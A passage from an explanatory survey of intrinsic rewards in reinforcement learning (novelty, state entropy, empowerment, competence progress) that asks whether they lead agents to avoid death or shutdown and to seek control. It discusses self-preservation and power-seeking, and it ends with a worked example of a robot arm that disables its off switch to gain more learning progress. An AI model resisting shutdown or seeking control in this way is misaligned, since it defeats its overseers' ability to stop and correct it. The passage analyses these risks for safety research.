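The floor is also a state, though, so perfectly even coverage would give it one eleventh of the weight. The arm can achieve this by keeping the ball on the table for about 240 steps and then dropping it, or by accepting a chance of about one in a thousand of dropping it at every step. The closer γ is to 1, the smaller that chance should be. If every step of an endless run counts equally, even a tiny constant chance is too high, because the ball would eventually spend almost all its time on the floor.

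With the count bonus, the arm's best choice depends on how much of the tabletop is still new. The table below gives the discounted total of all future bonuses, counting each step on the floor as another visit there.

| Earlier visits to each place on the table | Keep the ball on the table for good | Drop it now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 16 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 16 |

At first the arm would lose a lot of reward by dropping the ball. After the ball had visited each place on the table 100 times, the arm would gain by dropping it, because the floor would be the only new place left. An arm that planned perfectly would push the ball off after about 37 visits to each place. The bonus for the floor would then fade too, but by then the arm could have earned little more by keeping the ball on the table.

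Over an endless run, the fading bonus gives no lasting reason to prefer one state to another. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* for an environment with only four possible observations, where the average count bonus per step tends to zero whatever the agent does. In a world that keeps supplying new states, though, the agent would continue to have future bonuses to lose.

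An entropy maximiser can also get stuck if it has no better option. In a three-state example by Viteri and colleagues, both ways out of the starting state lead to states with no exit, and every optimal policy moves to a randomly chosen state and stays there.

Being switched off is like the ball's fall because the agent enters one state and can't get out. This reasoning resembles that of the power-seeking theorems that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines, in which agents avoid shutdown because it closes off their options.

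### Agents that maximise the variety of their future

The best-developed experiments on this subject use a slightly different objective. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. The value of a state is

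V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

where E denotes an average over possible futures. H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has chosen. The weights α and β set how much each of these counts.

A dead agent has only one action and one next state forever, so its action entropy, state entropy and value are all zero. An agent that can always choose freely among nine actions has a value of about 220 when γ is 0.99, α is 1 and β is 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore say the framework contains an implicit "survival instinct".

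In one test, a maximum occupancy agent moved around a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner. It could store 100 units of energy. Each step used one unit, a meal restored 10, and at zero the agent could no longer move. It was compared with an agent rewarded for food, whose share of random actions was adjusted so that both survived equally long. Over 50,000 steps, the maximum occupancy agent visited all four rooms, while the food-seeking agent spent most of its time near one food source. A purely random agent starved before it had explored much. When the maximum occupancy agent was low on energy, it went to the food with almost no variation in its route.

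In another grid, a cat chased the agent, which had a home the cat couldn't enter. The agent often led the cat around an obstacle and then went for the food the cat had left unguarded. It circled about equally often in each direction, but an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive came to circle clockwise up to 90% of the time.

In a third test, agents balanced a pole on a cart, and the run ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge. The agent rewarded for survival held the pole nearly upright. The maximum occupancy agent also avoided ending the run, but it took more risks because it kept swinging the pole from side to side.

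In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) extended the test to a world the agent couldn't fully observe. Food sources in two opposite corners of a 5 × 5 grid could be full or empty, and the agent could find out only by going there. It could store 30 units of energy and got 15 from a meal. With 15 units or fewer it mostly headed for food, and with more it moved more freely.

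They compared it with an active inference agent, which tries to reach preferred states and reduce its uncertainty. They gave this agent an explicit preference against running out of energy. At a setting where the two agents lived about equally long and acted about equally randomly, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. Other settings let the active inference agent live longer, but it then stayed close to one source. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, says the maximum occupancy principle inverts the usual picture by treating food as a means to go on living and exploring.

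These agents avoided terminal states largely because the objective defines a terminal state's value as zero and gives a higher value to any state that leaves the agent a real choice. In the grid worlds, the program also had all the rules and calculated the best policy exactly. The experiments are more informative about how an agent weighs survival against variety than about whether it values survival at all.

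This objective also differs from pure state coverage. In most of these runs β was zero, so the agents earned reward only for varied actions. An agent could get the full reward by moving at random in one corner if it always had nine actions available and enough food. A positive β rewards unpredictable results rather than visits to different places, so it doesn't turn the objective into coverage either.

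Rewarding unpredictable results can even work against survival and control. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the cart's motor unreliable on one half of the track, agents with a higher β spent more time on that half, and with some settings this shortened their lives considerably. In another test, the agent could open or close a fence confining a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time when β was 0 and nearly always when β was 1, because a free pet made the next state harder to predict. The agent with β at 1 gave up some control over its surroundings to get a higher reward.

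### Dying as a return to the familiar

Agents rewarded for surprise can avoid dying for a different reason. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for errors in predicting what would come next.

Burda and colleagues also gave the agents no signal that a game had ended. Training programs normally stop adding up future rewards when a game ends, so an agent loses out by dying whenever rewards are positive. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent can score well even if its only reward is 1 point for every step it stays alive. Without the signal, death was an ordinary event followed by the start of the next game.

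They found that the agents avoided dying anyway. Death took an agent back to the beginning, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated as the ball knocks some out, and losing the last life restores the complete wall.

This is an observation with a plausible explanation, and a direct test would have to change what follows death. If the explanation is right, an agent that started each new game somewhere unfamiliar would do less to avoid dying. The reward was for prediction error, so it isn't a pure measure of coverage. An agent with this reward can get stuck at a television showing unpredictable noise without visiting anywhere new.

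The random-network bonus comes closer to rewarding coverage. Burda and colleagues tested it in Montezuma's Revenge, a game full of deadly obstacles, without rewarding the agent for its score. In one version, the agent's future bonuses stopped counting at game over. In another, they continued into the next game. The agents with the continuing bonus explored more, and in one run they found 21 rooms. Burda and colleagues had argued that an agent that loses all future reward at game over might become too cautious to try a difficult jump towards a new room.

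The programmer therefore partly decides how much a novelty seeker loses by dying. A physical robot usually can't start over after it is destroyed. If it learned in a simulator where bonuses carried over from one game to the next, it might take risks that made sense only in the simulator, though this experiment didn't involve transfer to a physical robot.

### When danger is new

Dangerous states can attract an agent rewarded for covering new states, because an agent that has mostly stayed safe has rarely seen them. When Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one game of Montezuma's Revenge, it rose sharply when the agent lost a life and when it narrowly escaped an enemy. They also describe agents trained on both the bonus and the score. Once these agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest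 that they did this because such dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

Methods for safe exploration assume this problem exists. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, point out that earlier entropy-maximising methods can't guarantee that an agent stays within limits on safety or resources. They maximise the entropy of states and actions subject to a limit, such as a maximum expected cost, and subtract a penalty that grows with the square of any excess. They prove that the final policy comes close to the best permitted entropy and exceeds the limit by at most a small amount. But an engineer has to specify the cost in advance, so the method helps only with dangers that someone has anticipated.

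Agents that practise reaching goals need protection too. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a separate safety policy in a simulator to keep the agent out of terminal states, then holds that policy fixed while the agent learns to reach goals.

Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which the player has to keep up its health, food, water and energy, is a suitable setting for comparing how often agents die when trained purely for coverage and when trained on other rewards. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 13 agents in Crafter on a reward for state entropy and 13 on a novelty reward called NovelD, for a million steps each. However, their exploration scores measured achievements and map coverage, not survival.

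The study does give a reason to be cautious about predicting behaviour from formulas. The agents trained for entropy reached lower entropy than the other trained agents, including those rewarded for progress in the game itself. An agent that learns imperfectly may fall far short of its objective, so a trained arm may not behave like the ideal arm, which keeps its ball on the table for 240 steps.

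### Covering goals instead of states

An agent that practises goals also covers ground. The joystick robot's random goals kept leading it beyond what it had already done, and Péré and colleagues judged their arm by how evenly its outcomes were spread. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, make the connection exact for the case where each goal is a complete description of a state:

H(S) − H(S | G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

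S is the state at the end of an attempt and G is the goal. The left side is large if the agent ends up in many different states overall, but in a predictable one for any given goal. The right side is large if the agent sets diverse goals and reaches them, so that you can tell from the final state which goal it had. The two sides are always equal, so an agent that gets better at reaching a wide variety of goals is also covering states in a controlled way.

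The difficulty is choosing diverse goals when the program doesn't know which states are possible. Their algorithm, Skew-Fit, trains a model on the states the agent has reached and uses it to generate goals. Before each round of training, it gives every stored state a weight of

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α below zero

where q(s) is the model's present probability for that state. Suppose the ball ends up in the centre in 90% of attempts and in the corner in 10%. With α = −1, the corner's share of the training data rises to half, and with α = −0.5 it rises to a quarter. Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated rounds bring the goals towards an even spread over all possible states. They report that a physical robot learned to open a door in about five hours from camera images, with no reward written for the task.

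Skew-Fit's theory assumes that the agent always has some chance of reaching every state, and Pong and colleagues suggest ensuring this with occasional random actions in a world where every state can be reached from every other. A ball that falls off a table and can't get back breaks that assumption unless somebody returns it between attempts. If the ball is returned, Skew-Fit would treat the floor as one more place to cover. With ten places on the table, the agent would end up aiming for the floor in about one attempt in eleven, indefinitely. They don't discuss such a case.

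An arm that instead chose goals by competence progress would soon stop improving at knocking a ball off a table, because that is easy, and would then choose that goal only at random. The engineer could also leave the floor out of the goal space so that the arm never aimed to put the ball there, although the ball might still fall while the arm was trying something else.

The difference between coverage and competence drives is therefore smaller than their names suggest. Both can spread an agent over many outcomes. They differ in which outcomes count and in what makes the reward fade, as the ball shows:

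| Situation | Count bonus | State entropy | Competence progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rarely visited place that the arm can already reach reliably | High | Worth visiting until its share is even | None |
| A familiar place that the arm is getting better at reaching | Low | Worth no more than other places | High |
| All places familiar and mastered | Close to zero | Still favours even visits | None |
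| Ball on the floor for good | High at first, then fades | Large, lasting loss if it happens early | None once practice no longer changes anything |

Another example from Viteri and colleagues shows how their count bonus can reward coverage without learning. A machine has an alarm that may or may not ring one day, and the agent must choose permanently between two modes at the start. One mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns the machine's display off. The other keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the count bonus chooses the display, because it gives more varied observations. The agent can't learn anything from the display, so its progress in predicting it would be zero. Rewarding information doesn't always avoid such mistakes. Viteri and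 colleagues also found information-based rewards whose best policies gather less useful evidence than the agent could have had.

Even the difference in fading depends on there being a limited number of things to learn. On a table with ten places, an arm rewarded for competence progress eventually runs out of reward, just as it does with the count bonus. If a program keeps inventing new tasks, as OMNI-EPIC does, there may always be more progress to make, and the arm would still lose a chance to earn reward whenever the ball fell to the floor.

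## Competence rewards that value influence itself

Some definitions of competence reward a robot arm simply for being able to move a ball. Under these definitions, the arm would lose reward by dropping the ball, even if it had nothing left to learn. Whether competence as a motive leads to control-seeking therefore depends on which formula the designer means by "competence".

### Four meanings of competence

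Lintunen and colleagues looked for reinforcement-learning formulas to fit each of four meanings of competence that an earlier analysis had found in texts on self-determination theory. Their matching was conceptual, and they ran no experiments.

For effectance, their example is RIDE, whose reward for changing the surroundings fades with repetition:

reward = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

Here φ turns an observation into a list of features that the agent can affect, ‖ ‖ is the distance between two such lists, and N(s′) is the number of visits to the new state.

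Skill use means noticing a chance to use a skill, or noticing that one is using it. Suppose the agent has a set of numbered skills and g is the number of the one it is carrying out. Its reward can then be

reward = log q(g | s′)

where q is the probability that a second network, looking only at the resulting state, gives to the correct number. This formula comes from DIAYN, short for Diversity Is All You Need.

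Task performance means doing well at something one has set out to do. In Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals (RIG), the program compresses camera images into a latent space, picks a goal g there, and computes

reward = −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖

The reward rises to zero as the ball reaches its goal. The arm then gets no extra reward for being able to move the ball elsewhere.

Capacity growth means observing a gain in the strength or range of one's skills. Learning progress directly measures gains in strength, so it fits best in this category. But Lintunen and colleagues also place it under skill use, because programs use it to choose which skill to practise, and under task performance, because it helps programs find tasks of suitable difficulty.

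It is less clear how to reward growth in the range of skills. Lintunen and colleagues describe a system from 2004 that adds a skill whenever the agent first observes one of a few events that its designers had marked as important, such as a light turning on. The agent receives a reward of about 1 − P for reaching such an event, where P is roughly the probability that the skill for that event would lead there at once. The reward therefore shrinks as the skill improves. The system adds skills automatically, and the agent gets no reward for how many it has.

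Unlike these four formulas, empowerment rewards an agent for influence it holds but doesn't use. One of the programs that Lintunen and colleagues list under skill use derives its reward from empowerment.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the concept through everyday preferences. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they would rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned. The paper suggests that these preferences all reflect a wish to be prepared. It presents empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, as a way to measure preparedness.

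The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

where A is the agent's action and S′ is what it senses afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, or how much you could learn about the action by looking at the result. The first entropy, H(S′ | s), is high if many different results are possible. The second, H(S′ | A, s), is the uncertainty that remains once you know the action. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do from that state, whatever it actually does.

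Suppose the arm has four possible pushes and each would send the ball to a different place. If it chose among them with equal probability, the result would have an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the push would remove all the uncertainty, so the empowerment is 2 bits. If the ball is out of reach, all four movements leave it in the same place and the empowerment is zero. Empowerment is also zero if every push sends the ball to one of the four places at random, because the result then doesn't depend on the push. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

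An arm whose actions are only partly reliable can still have some empowerment. If it has two pushes and each goes the wrong way 10% of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if both always work.

Designers usually compute empowerment over several steps, treating each sequence of actions as one action. In an early test with a 10 × 10 maze, an agent could move in four directions or stay still. Depending on where it started, its empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable positions) to 5.52 bits (about 46). An agent rewarded for empowerment would go where its empowerment was highest and stay there.

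Empowerment depends on what the agent can sense as well as what it can do. Klyubin's group put a box in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was highest near the box. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same at every position, although the agent's physical effect was unchanged. Adding a sensor may therefore give an agent rewarded for empowerment a new goal.

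Looking further ahead doesn't always strengthen the preference for well-placed states. An agent that plans 100 steps ahead in the maze can reach any of the 100 positions from any other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and it has no reason to prefer one place. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". But by the same formula, the agent would still have zero empowerment in a trap it couldn't leave.

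Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and say that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid dying. They don't discuss off switches, but the same formula applies. If the arm senses nothing and moves nothing once it is off, being off has an empowerment of zero, so an arm that expected a person to switch it off would lose reward by letting them. With a task reward, staying on is useful only as a means to the task, whereas an empowerment maximiser earns reward only for keeping and widening its options, so control-seeking is its whole objective.

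Rewarding influence can also affect other people or agents. Salge and colleagues report studies in which several agents shared an environment and each maximised its own empowerment. In some situations all the agents ended up with high empowerment, while in others one could gain empowerment only by reducing another's.

Empowerment and curiosity also motivate different behavior. Salge and colleagues write that empowerment wasn't designed for exploration, and that an agent with high empowerment is satisfied even if it knows little about the rest of its environment.

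### How a program estimates influence

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so a program usually can't compare them all. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a common shortcut. The program trains a predictor that looks at the states before and after an action and guesses which action came between them. The agent then gets

reward = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

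where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the action the agent took, and π is the probability with which the agent chose it. If the arm picks among four pushes with equal probability and the predictor always recognises the push, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼, or 2 bits. If the predictor can only guess, it is zero.

On average, this reward can't exceed the empowerment of the state. Researchers call such an estimate a variational lower bound. It can be lower than the true empowerment because the predictor is still poor or because the agent doesn't vary its actions in the most informative way. The estimate can therefore rise either because the arm has moved to a place where its pushes have more distinct results or because the predictor has become better at recognising the same pushes in the same place.

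### Skills that can be told apart

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC, 2016) and DIAYN (2019) apply the same idea to whole skills instead of single actions. The program picks a skill number, the agent acts for a while with that number as an extra input, and a network called the discriminator predicts the number from what happened. The numbers initially correspond to no particular behavior, but the agent receives reward when the discriminator is correct, so it gradually learns to behave differently for each number.

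VIC's reward, as Lintunen and colleagues give it, is

reward = log q(g | s₀, sₜ) − log p(g | s₀)

where s₀ and sₜ are the first and last observations and p is the probability with which the program picked skill g. With four equally likely skills that send the ball to four different corners, the reward reaches 2 bits. If all four leave the ball in the same place, it is zero. These are the same values as in the example with four pushes, because the average reward is again an estimate of mutual information, now between the skill and the result.

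VIC also learns which skills to choose from each starting state, more often choosing those that have earned the most reward there. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) reports that DIAYN's designers found VIC ended up practising only a handful of skills. DIAYN therefore picks every skill with equal probability, which keeps them all in training but gives skills that have stopped improving as much practice as those that are still improving.

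Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger's own method uses learning progress to make that choice. For each skill, it measures how far the discriminator's average error has fallen over recent practice. It averages this over all the skills and credits the result to the skill the agent has just practised, then chooses skills with high credit more often. They tested it with 20 skills in three simulated environments, with five runs in each, and the choice of skills didn't collapse. In one environment, which simulates a running animal, the skills became distinguishable earlier than with DIAYN, although DIAYN's skills eventually did too. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

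Here, as in MAGELLAN, learning progress determines only what the agent practises next. The agent still receives reward for making recognisable movements. A designer could therefore truthfully describe such a robot as driven by learning progress, even though a different reward shapes everything it does within an attempt.

An agent needs to do less to make its skills recognisable than to be influential. Twenty skills can carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, so once the discriminator always recognises the skills, the agent gains no more reward from further influence. It would still lose reward if something stopped it from producing distinct results. Neither point appears in the papers on the method, but both follow from the formula.

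The differences are easiest to see in three situations. In the table, only the ball's position counts as the state, except that empowerment also depends on whether the arm can reach the ball.

| Reward | Arm rests within reach of the ball | Arm repeats a push it has mastered | Arm gets better at a new push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectance (RIDE) | None | Fades with repetition | Depends on how far and how often the ball moves |
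| Skill use (DIAYN) | Low, because all skills look alike | High if the push identifies the skill | Rises as the skill becomes recognisable |
| Task performance (RIG) | Depends only on the ball's distance from the goal | High if the push reaches the goal | Rises as the ball lands closer |
| Capacity growth (competence progress) | None | None | High |
| Empowerment | High | High if the ball stays within reach | High if the ball stays within reach |

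Only an arm rewarded for empowerment can earn a high reward indefinitely for influence it never uses.

### Lava, ice and a safe corner

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares agents rewarded for empowerment with agents rewarded for curiosity in a world where exploring can be fatal. It uses "competence" to mean empowerment, so its results don't show how an agent rewarded for succeeding or improving at goals would behave.

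The world was a grid with walls, lava and ice. Lava ended the episode. On ice, the agent slipped and couldn't control where it ended up. The agent started in the upper right corner and had to pass through a bottleneck of walls and lava. To reach the larger area beyond it, the agent could take a short route over ice or a longer, more reliable one. At each step, it could move forward, turn left or turn right.

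The agents had no task in this grid, and each received one of five rewards:

- Novelty was higher for states that the agent had visited less often.
- Information gain measured how much the agent could expect its model of the world to change after seeing the result of an action.
- Empowerment measured its influence over the next state, looking one step ahead.
- The last two rewards combined information gain and empowerment, one by adding them and the other by multiplying them.

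Mantiuk and colleagues first tested a simple tabular agent, which knew its position and direction and counted how often each action led to each result. They ran it for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds per reward. The agent rewarded for information gain explored most thoroughly, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the ice and slipped into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed in its starting state and never died. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable places as soon as it recognised them, which gave it a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

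Mantiuk and colleagues don't explain in detail why the empowerment agent stayed where it was, but their definitions suggest a reason. With three actions, one-step empowerment can't exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent facing a wall already has this maximum, since it can turn left, turn right or bump into the wall and stay as it is. The agent also estimated zero empowerment in places it hadn't tried, because its model initially treated all results as equally likely whatever it did. A longer horizon would probably have made the corner less attractive, as it does in the maze.

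The result is therefore weak evidence about whether rewarding empowerment makes agents protect themselves, because an agent that doesn't move will avoid lava whatever its reward. An experimenter would have to threaten the agent's corner and see whether it acted to keep its options open.

A second agent, based on a program called DreamerV3, ran for a million steps and had to learn its own description of the world from images. With empowerment as its reward, it explored the whole starting room but never got past the bottleneck. Combining the rewards helped this agent less than it had helped the tabular agent.

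Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer agents in four simpler kinds of world, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. The agents trained on intrinsic rewards alone and were tested on external rewards in new layouts. Those trained on novelty or information gain did best in predictable worlds, and those trained on empowerment did better in random ones. Combined rewards generally worked at least as well as either one alone.

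The empowerment agents' movements during this training are more informative about control-seeking. In predictable worlds, they settled far from walls and lava, or near the start. Measurements of their distance from the walls showed that they kept many future paths open, though no goal required it. In random worlds, where walls or balls could block them at any time, they kept moving instead of settling, which preserved their influence. By contrast, agents rewarded for information gain became fixated on the randomly moving walls, even though in theory this reward should fade once there is nothing left to learn.

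A preference for open space is only a mild form of control-seeking. The grids contained no off switch, no people and nothing to hoard. Mantiuk and colleagues also didn't test learning progress on goals. The most similar reward they tested was information gain, and the agent with that reward took the most risks. But dying ended only the current episode, so the agent lost little by it.

### Does curiosity lead an ideal agent to seek power?

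Mantiuk's group treated curiosity and empowerment as separate rewards that a designer can combine. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the two are already linked in an ideal agent. Most accounts explain power-seeking as a means to later reward. Hayashi and Takahashi claim that it can also come directly from an agent's drive to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open.

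Their argument concerns AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, updates the probability of each from experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A later version, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions so that it needs less search. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, which under suitable conditions comes to perform as well as the optimal policy, π*.

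The argument goes as follows. Hayashi and Takahashi add to Self-AIXI's objective a penalty for the gap between π* and ζ. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. They then take the variational estimate of empowerment, identify its two probability distributions with the two policies, and obtain

variational empowerment = I − D

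where I is the mutual information between the agent's actions and what follows, and D is summed over the steps ahead. As the agent learns, D falls to zero, so its variational empowerment rises. They conclude that an agent that becomes optimal also maximises empowerment, and will therefore tend to seek power. They add that the concern applies even to an AI scientist that pursues the truth purely out of curiosity.

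But D can fall to zero while I stays the same. Suppose the arm is stuck where it can't reach the ball, so its movements make no difference and I is zero. If D is 1 bit at first, the variational empowerment is −1 bit. After the agent has learned, D is zero and the variational empowerment has risen to zero, but the arm is still stuck and has no more influence than before. For the argument to work, the agent would have to choose states because I is larger there, and a fall in D doesn't show that it does.

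The meaning of I is also inconsistent. Empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing actions, but Hayashi and Takahashi's equations use the optimal policy's probabilities. If the world is deterministic and one action is always best, the optimal policy always takes it. An observer could then predict every action in advance, and the results would reveal nothing new about the actions, so I is zero under the optimal policy, however many options the agent has.

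Finally, the result holds in the limit where the agent behaves like AIXI, and AIXI chooses actions only by expected reward. Hayashi and Takahashi describe a choice between two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which offers more control. They write that an agent that pursues only reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more control. But if Self-AIXI ends up choosing as AIXI does, any lasting preference for control has to come from the later rewards that control makes possible, which is the familiar explanation they wanted to add to. The new penalty also isn't necessary for the convergence, since setting its weight to zero gives back the original Self-AIXI.

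These objections don't show that curious agents are safe. An agent rewarded for I or for empowerment would have a direct reason to seek influence. An agent rewarded for information might also keep its options open for future experiments, but that would again be a means to a reward. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, and their theory assumes unlimited computing power. They establish a formal resemblance between learning to act well and tightening an estimate of empowerment, but we can't infer from it which states the agent will prefer.

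### Toys, notebooks and batteries

Even an agent that successfully maximises its influence may do nothing that people would recognise as seizing power. Belikov's September 2026 tutorial and research agenda lists ways in which empowerment and similar rewards go wrong. In most of them, the agent finds an easy source of reward and stays with it.

His main example is a switch with many settings. It responds immediately and predictably, so an agent rewarded for empowerment can keep flipping it forever. A notebook yields even more reward. If a robot writes k symbols from an alphabet of K, an observer can read back every action, and the robot earns k log K. Ten random letters earn 47 bits, compared with 2 bits for four pushes of a ball. Two agents can also reward each other by exchanging random messages. Both earn the maximum as long as each reply depends predictably on the message, even though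 the messages contain nothing useful.

DIAYN has a similar loophole. An agent that starts in the middle of a disc can divide it into slices, one for each skill. The discriminator can then recognise the skills while the agent is still close to the centre, so the agent never needs to visit the rest of the disc. Adding more skills may only make the slices thinner.

Empowerment computed over too short a horizon can also underestimate the agent's influence. Suppose a lamp lights up only if two successive button presses differ. The first press has no visible effect, and an agent that doesn't remember it can't predict how the second will affect the lamp. One-step empowerment is therefore zero at both steps, but two-step empowerment is 1 bit because the two presses together control the lamp.

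Belikov thinks agents probably can't overcome the attraction of such toys by themselves. He suggests changing the environment so that they can't play with one toy forever, for instance by giving them a limited supply of energy. When an agent's energy runs low, its movements become weaker and less predictable, so its empowerment falls. As an illustration, suppose a push goes wrong 10% of the time at half charge and 50% of the time when the battery is almost flat. The empowerment of an arm with two pushes then drops from 1 bit at full charge to 0.53 bits and then to zero. The agent gets no reward for eating or recharging, but Belikov expects it to learn to avoid low energy and return regularly to a place where it can recharge.

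This remedy for idleness gives the agent a reason to acquire resources. The agent has no particular goal, so a full battery is valuable only because it preserves the agent's influence. Belikov presents this as an advantage that makes the agent behave like a living organism. He also expects that competing agents will need to find new things to control or defend the ones they have, and he thinks agents that each maximise their own empowerment may end up dominating one another. He doesn't discuss shutdown, but a person who cuts the power would reduce the agent's empowerment just as an empty battery would.

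He proposes three experiments but reports no results from them. One would test whether small modules in a network, each with its own memory and intrinsic reward, take on different roles without a shared objective. Another would train an agent at two levels. The lower level would first practise with a reward that mixes learning progress, prediction error and diversity. The upper level would then set goals for it, and the lower level would earn reward for getting closer to a goal at each step. This reward doesn't measure learning progress, because an agent that had already mastered the goal would still earn it.

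The remaining experiment, which bears most directly on control-seeking, would have predators with limited energy hunt prey in a world that also contained a controllable toy and a source of noise. Belikov would record how long the predators spent with the toy, how much energy they kept, and how low it got before they set off after prey. Predators might chase prey simply because its movement is interesting, so he would compare moving prey with food that stays still. He would also run a version in which low energy has no effect on the predators' movements. If agents rewarded for empowerment gathered food only when a lack of it would weaken their control, that would be good evidence that they sought food for the sake of influence.

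## Whether a reward for progress gives a reason to seek control

A robot arm rewarded for empowerment would lose reward whenever someone switched it off, while one rewarded for competence progress would lose only the reward for improvement it had yet to make. That could be a lot or nothing, depending on what the arm still has to learn, and the loss would affect its behavior only if its program predicted reward far enough ahead to include it.

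### The case that it doesn't

Progress on a mastered goal is zero, so a robot arm that can already put a ball anywhere on a table gets no reward for keeping that ability.

A reward for progress also gives no state a lasting value, so the arm, unlike an empowerment maximiser, has no ongoing reason to stay in one position, guard a charger or hold on to a ball.

Most of these robots also choose their goals with a bandit algorithm, which doesn't represent future practice, so they can't act to protect their chances to practice later.

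Only part of this is specific to progress, though. Novelty bonuses also fade once an agent has been everywhere. The lack of planning comes from the bandit, so it would equally restrain a robot that chose goals by novelty, and giving a progress-driven robot a planner would remove this restraint.

### What the rewards add up to

*Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Tasks with Non-Stationary Interdependencies* (Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that has a limited time to explore before people start giving it tasks. It doesn't know how long it has, and its objective is to have the highest possible average competence across all its goals when the time runs out. Its reward for practising a goal is the resulting gain in competence, C(t + t′) − C(t), where t′ is the length of the practice.

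Adding up these gains over T sessions gives

(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + … + (C_T − C_{T−1}) = C_T − C₀

Every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. Romero and colleagues don't write out this telescoping sum, but it explains why their reward suits their objective. The starting competence C₀ is fixed when the robot begins, so an agent that maximises its total progress over its lifetime also maximises its final competence.

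An agent whose objective is final competence has a reason to want anything that raises it. More practice time raises it as long as there is something left to learn. New learnable goals, a table where nobody disturbs the ball, and spare parts for a worn joint also raise it. Romero and colleagues treat the length of the learning period as something the robot can't affect. If the robot could affect it, the same objective would favour extending it.

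The sum also limits what the arm can gain from a limited set of goals, because competence at each goal can't exceed 1. Failing on purpose and then recovering earns nothing, because the loss cancels the later gain. The arm may even do better by being switched off. If a worn motor is about to reduce its success rate from 0.90 to 0.70, carrying on earns −0.20 and stopping earns zero.

With a discount factor, the terms don't cancel completely. Over an endless run, the total becomes

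(1 − γ)(C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …) − C₀

which is a weighted average of the arm's competence over time, minus its starting competence. The arm therefore does better by learning early. If someone switches it off, its progress from then on is zero, which has the same effect in this formula as competence staying at its last value. The arm effectively keeps the credit for everything it has learned. An arm that got a reward for each success would lose that income when switched off, even if it had nothing left to learn.

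### An arm with an off switch

Suppose the arm has the three goals from the earlier example. It has mastered goal A, can't achieve goal C, and succeeds at goal B 30% of the time. Its success rate on B rises by 10 percentage points per session until it reaches 90%. A person will switch the arm off after two sessions, but if it spends the first session disabling the switch, it will run for ten sessions in total.

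If the arm complies, it practises B twice and gains 0.20. If it disables the switch, it gains nothing in the first session but has nine sessions left. It needs only six to master B, so it gains 0.60. An arm that plans over its whole run and maximises only total progress will therefore disable the switch.

The advantage disappears as the arm runs out of things to learn, and returns if it gets something new.

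| What is left to learn | Total progress if it complies | Total progress if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| B, now at 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B, now at 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nothing, with B at 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| A new goal D, improving by 0.05 per session | 0.10 | 0.45 |

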